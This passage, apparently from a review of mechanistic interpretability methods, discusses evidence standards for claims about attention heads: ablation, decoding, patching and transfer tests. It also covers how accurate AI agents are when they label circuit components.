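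Two people then independently rated 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, and they counted 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they settled disagreements. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section, so finding none adds little to the result from the ten papers. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement).

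A paper without such a section may still have tested its assumptions. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported that the indirect-object circuit failed their hardest completeness test. Lin and Liu rate that paper as partially discussing its assumptions. They want authors to number their assumptions and state which finding would count against each one, though they acknowledge that this could become boilerplate.

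### Four kinds of evidence about the same head

The audits compare wording with methods. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested directly whether heads that look important and informative also carry the operation that a paper might attribute to them. The experiments used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of short questions, about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke collected four kinds of evidence:

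1. **Necessity.** Set a head's output to zero and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. The selected heads had to damage one family of questions more than the others.
2. **Decodability.** Train a classifier to read from the head's output which family a question belongs to, or which operation it asks for.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** Set the head to zero, restore its original output at some of the tokens, and measure the share of the damage that this repairs.
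4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Copy the head's output from a question that asks for one operation into a question that asks for another, and check whether the model switches operations.

Quirke's main example is Qwen answering questions like "What time is it 3 hours after 4:00?". Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of what it was. The largest drop in any other family was 0.486. The leading head, 0.0, had most of its effect while the model was processing the question. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% at the answer tokens. A paper might conclude from these results that head 0.0 signals whether to add or subtract.

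Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition question into a matched subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where both questions asked for the same operation, the increase was 1.338, or about 3.8 times. The control has no change of operation to transfer, so its increase must come from something else that the head's output carries about the source question. The first increase therefore doesn't show that the patch transferred the operation. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including some in an impossible format. Quirke concludes that the patch moved general context from one question to the other.

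The other heads that passed the repair test also failed to transfer. Across the eight heads and head sets that Quirke tabulates, restoring outputs within the prompt repaired at least 0.82 of the damage, but copying them between questions had almost no effect, moved the score the wrong way, or had no more effect than the controls.

Some of these cases are weaker than the table suggests, because "decodable" can refer to either the family or the operation. For Mistral's comparison questions, a classifier that read all five selected heads together identified the family with 91% accuracy, but a classifier that read the leading head, 8.1, identified the kind of comparison only 4% of the time. If a head's output doesn't indicate whether the question asks for the largest or the smallest number, we wouldn't expect copying that output to transfer the instruction.

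### Could the transfer test have succeeded?

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect an operation when one is there. Quirke ran two positive controls:

- **A function vector in Qwen.** When the prompt left the task unspecified, adding a vector for the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect, and the success rate stayed at 0.
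- **Small transformers trained to add and subtract modulo 10.** In one of three training runs, the network stored the operation compactly at a single token. Changing that state made the network switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 4% without the change and 33% for the strongest random control. The other two networks did not form such a state, so they could not show whether the method works.

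In the transfer tests, the prompt always asks for a competing operation. The function vector control failed in that situation, and in the small network control the state was in the residual stream, not in a head's output. So neither control shows that the method would detect an operation carried by an attention head in a large model.

Quirke cautions that the results do not prove that an operation is absent. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question family, with 25 questions per family, and only selected attention heads. The operation could instead be in MLP layers, in a direction of the residual stream or in a larger group of heads.

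Another experiment tested for such a direction in Qwen on problems of the form (a ± b) × c. A classifier could easily tell whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 10.9%. In one of the two cases, the added direction barely affected the output, so that result is weaker.

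The transfer test also covers only one role, selecting an operation. A head that copies a number to the end of the prompt would fail the test but still have a precise function. Some heads do pass similar tests. When Wang and colleagues swapped the S-inhibition heads' position signal between prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name.

### What an ablation removed

Even the claim that a head matters requires more checks than most papers report. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, started from a fault in existing code for removing heads from GPT-2 small. Each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes the heads' contributions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The code set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after the multiplication, so it removed part of every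 head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution.

Huang compared this method with a correct ablation on a copying task, in which the network sees four words and then the first three again. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was among the five most important under both methods.

Accuracy was a poor measure of the damage from removing a head. GPT-2 small was right on 99.5% of the copying prompts, so removing one could make it much less confident without changing its answers. It got every answer wrong on a set of addition problems, so its accuracy there couldn't fall. The log-probability of the right answer can change in both cases.

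Using that measure, Huang selected the five most important heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws from either group had as large an effect as the selected heads. The importance of these heads is therefore well established, at least when they are set to zero, the only kind of ablation Huang tried.

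The heads' importance on the copying task doesn't mean that they are specialised for copying. The damage to copying exceeded the damage to addition by 0.139, but 7.8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the effect of the selected heads was more specific to copying.

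The ranking also missed the heads that researchers associate with this task. None of the five selected heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) is among the four induction heads in the indirect-object circuit. Three are in the first layer, where the two-head induction mechanism cannot operate, so naming the five heads after the task would have mislabelled at least those three.

### Labels written by AI agents

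Researchers have begun to use AI agents to label components. These agents are language models that choose experiments, run them with software tools and revise their hypotheses. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuits. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched those in the papers. The agent often agreed with the published labels, but a version that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass did about as well, so it was unclear how much the agent's experiments had contributed.

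Memory may be part of the explanation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number, along with their classes. It also listed head 1.4, which is not in the published circuit, as a duplicate token head. An agent that recites a paper gets credit even for labels that later researchers have questioned, such as those of heads 0.1 and 0.10.

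To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's agreement with the published labels hardly changed at low values of α but dropped substantially above 0.7. The agent therefore uses the evidence, since α would make no difference if it were only reciting. Its good performance at moderate noise levels could come from memory or from recognising the real pattern through the noise.

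Agreement with a paper is also a poor standard when the paper's label is doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They also tried a test that needs no published labels. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the network's predictions. They used the size of this change as the distance between heads, then scored how well a grouping separates similar heads from different ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The groups from the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, so the published groups are better than chance but not sharply separated. The test only checks which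 heads belong together, so a group of similar heads could still have the wrong name.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers whose circuits follow from known programs. The agents had to assign one of five roles to each of 163 components and describe what it does. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% of the roles right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The descriptions were less reliable, and no agent averaged more than 0.59 out of 1.

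The agents' hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and the main difficulty was testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts but designed weaker tests. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, only made observations in 12, and in the other four guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still identified the overall task as often as the agent that had to test its hypotheses, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the agent has tested it.

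Good results on small networks also did not guarantee good results on a real model. Khan and colleagues gave three of the agents a published ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component whose output pointed to the answer as a cause of the answer, although interventions showed otherwise.

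### Which evidence supports which claim

The table extends the distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between causal relevance and causal role to the claims that papers make most often.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| The component matters for the behaviour | A correct ablation or patch, measured with a continuous score on new prompts and compared with random components from the same layers | Damage that would affect many other tasks too |
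| It carries certain information | Swaps between prompts that differ in that information and change the answer as predicted, by more than controls in which the information stays the same | A probe reads information that later layers don't use, or a patch moves the whole context |
| It transforms its inputs in a certain way | Measurements of both its inputs and its output, and a test that keeps only the proposed operation and checks that the behaviour survives | The component passes on a result that an earlier one computed |
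| The whole network follows a certain algorithm | Interventions on several variables and the links between them, failed tests of rival algorithms, and correct predictions of the network's errors | A flexible alignment map supplies the computation, or a faithful circuit has the wrong labels |
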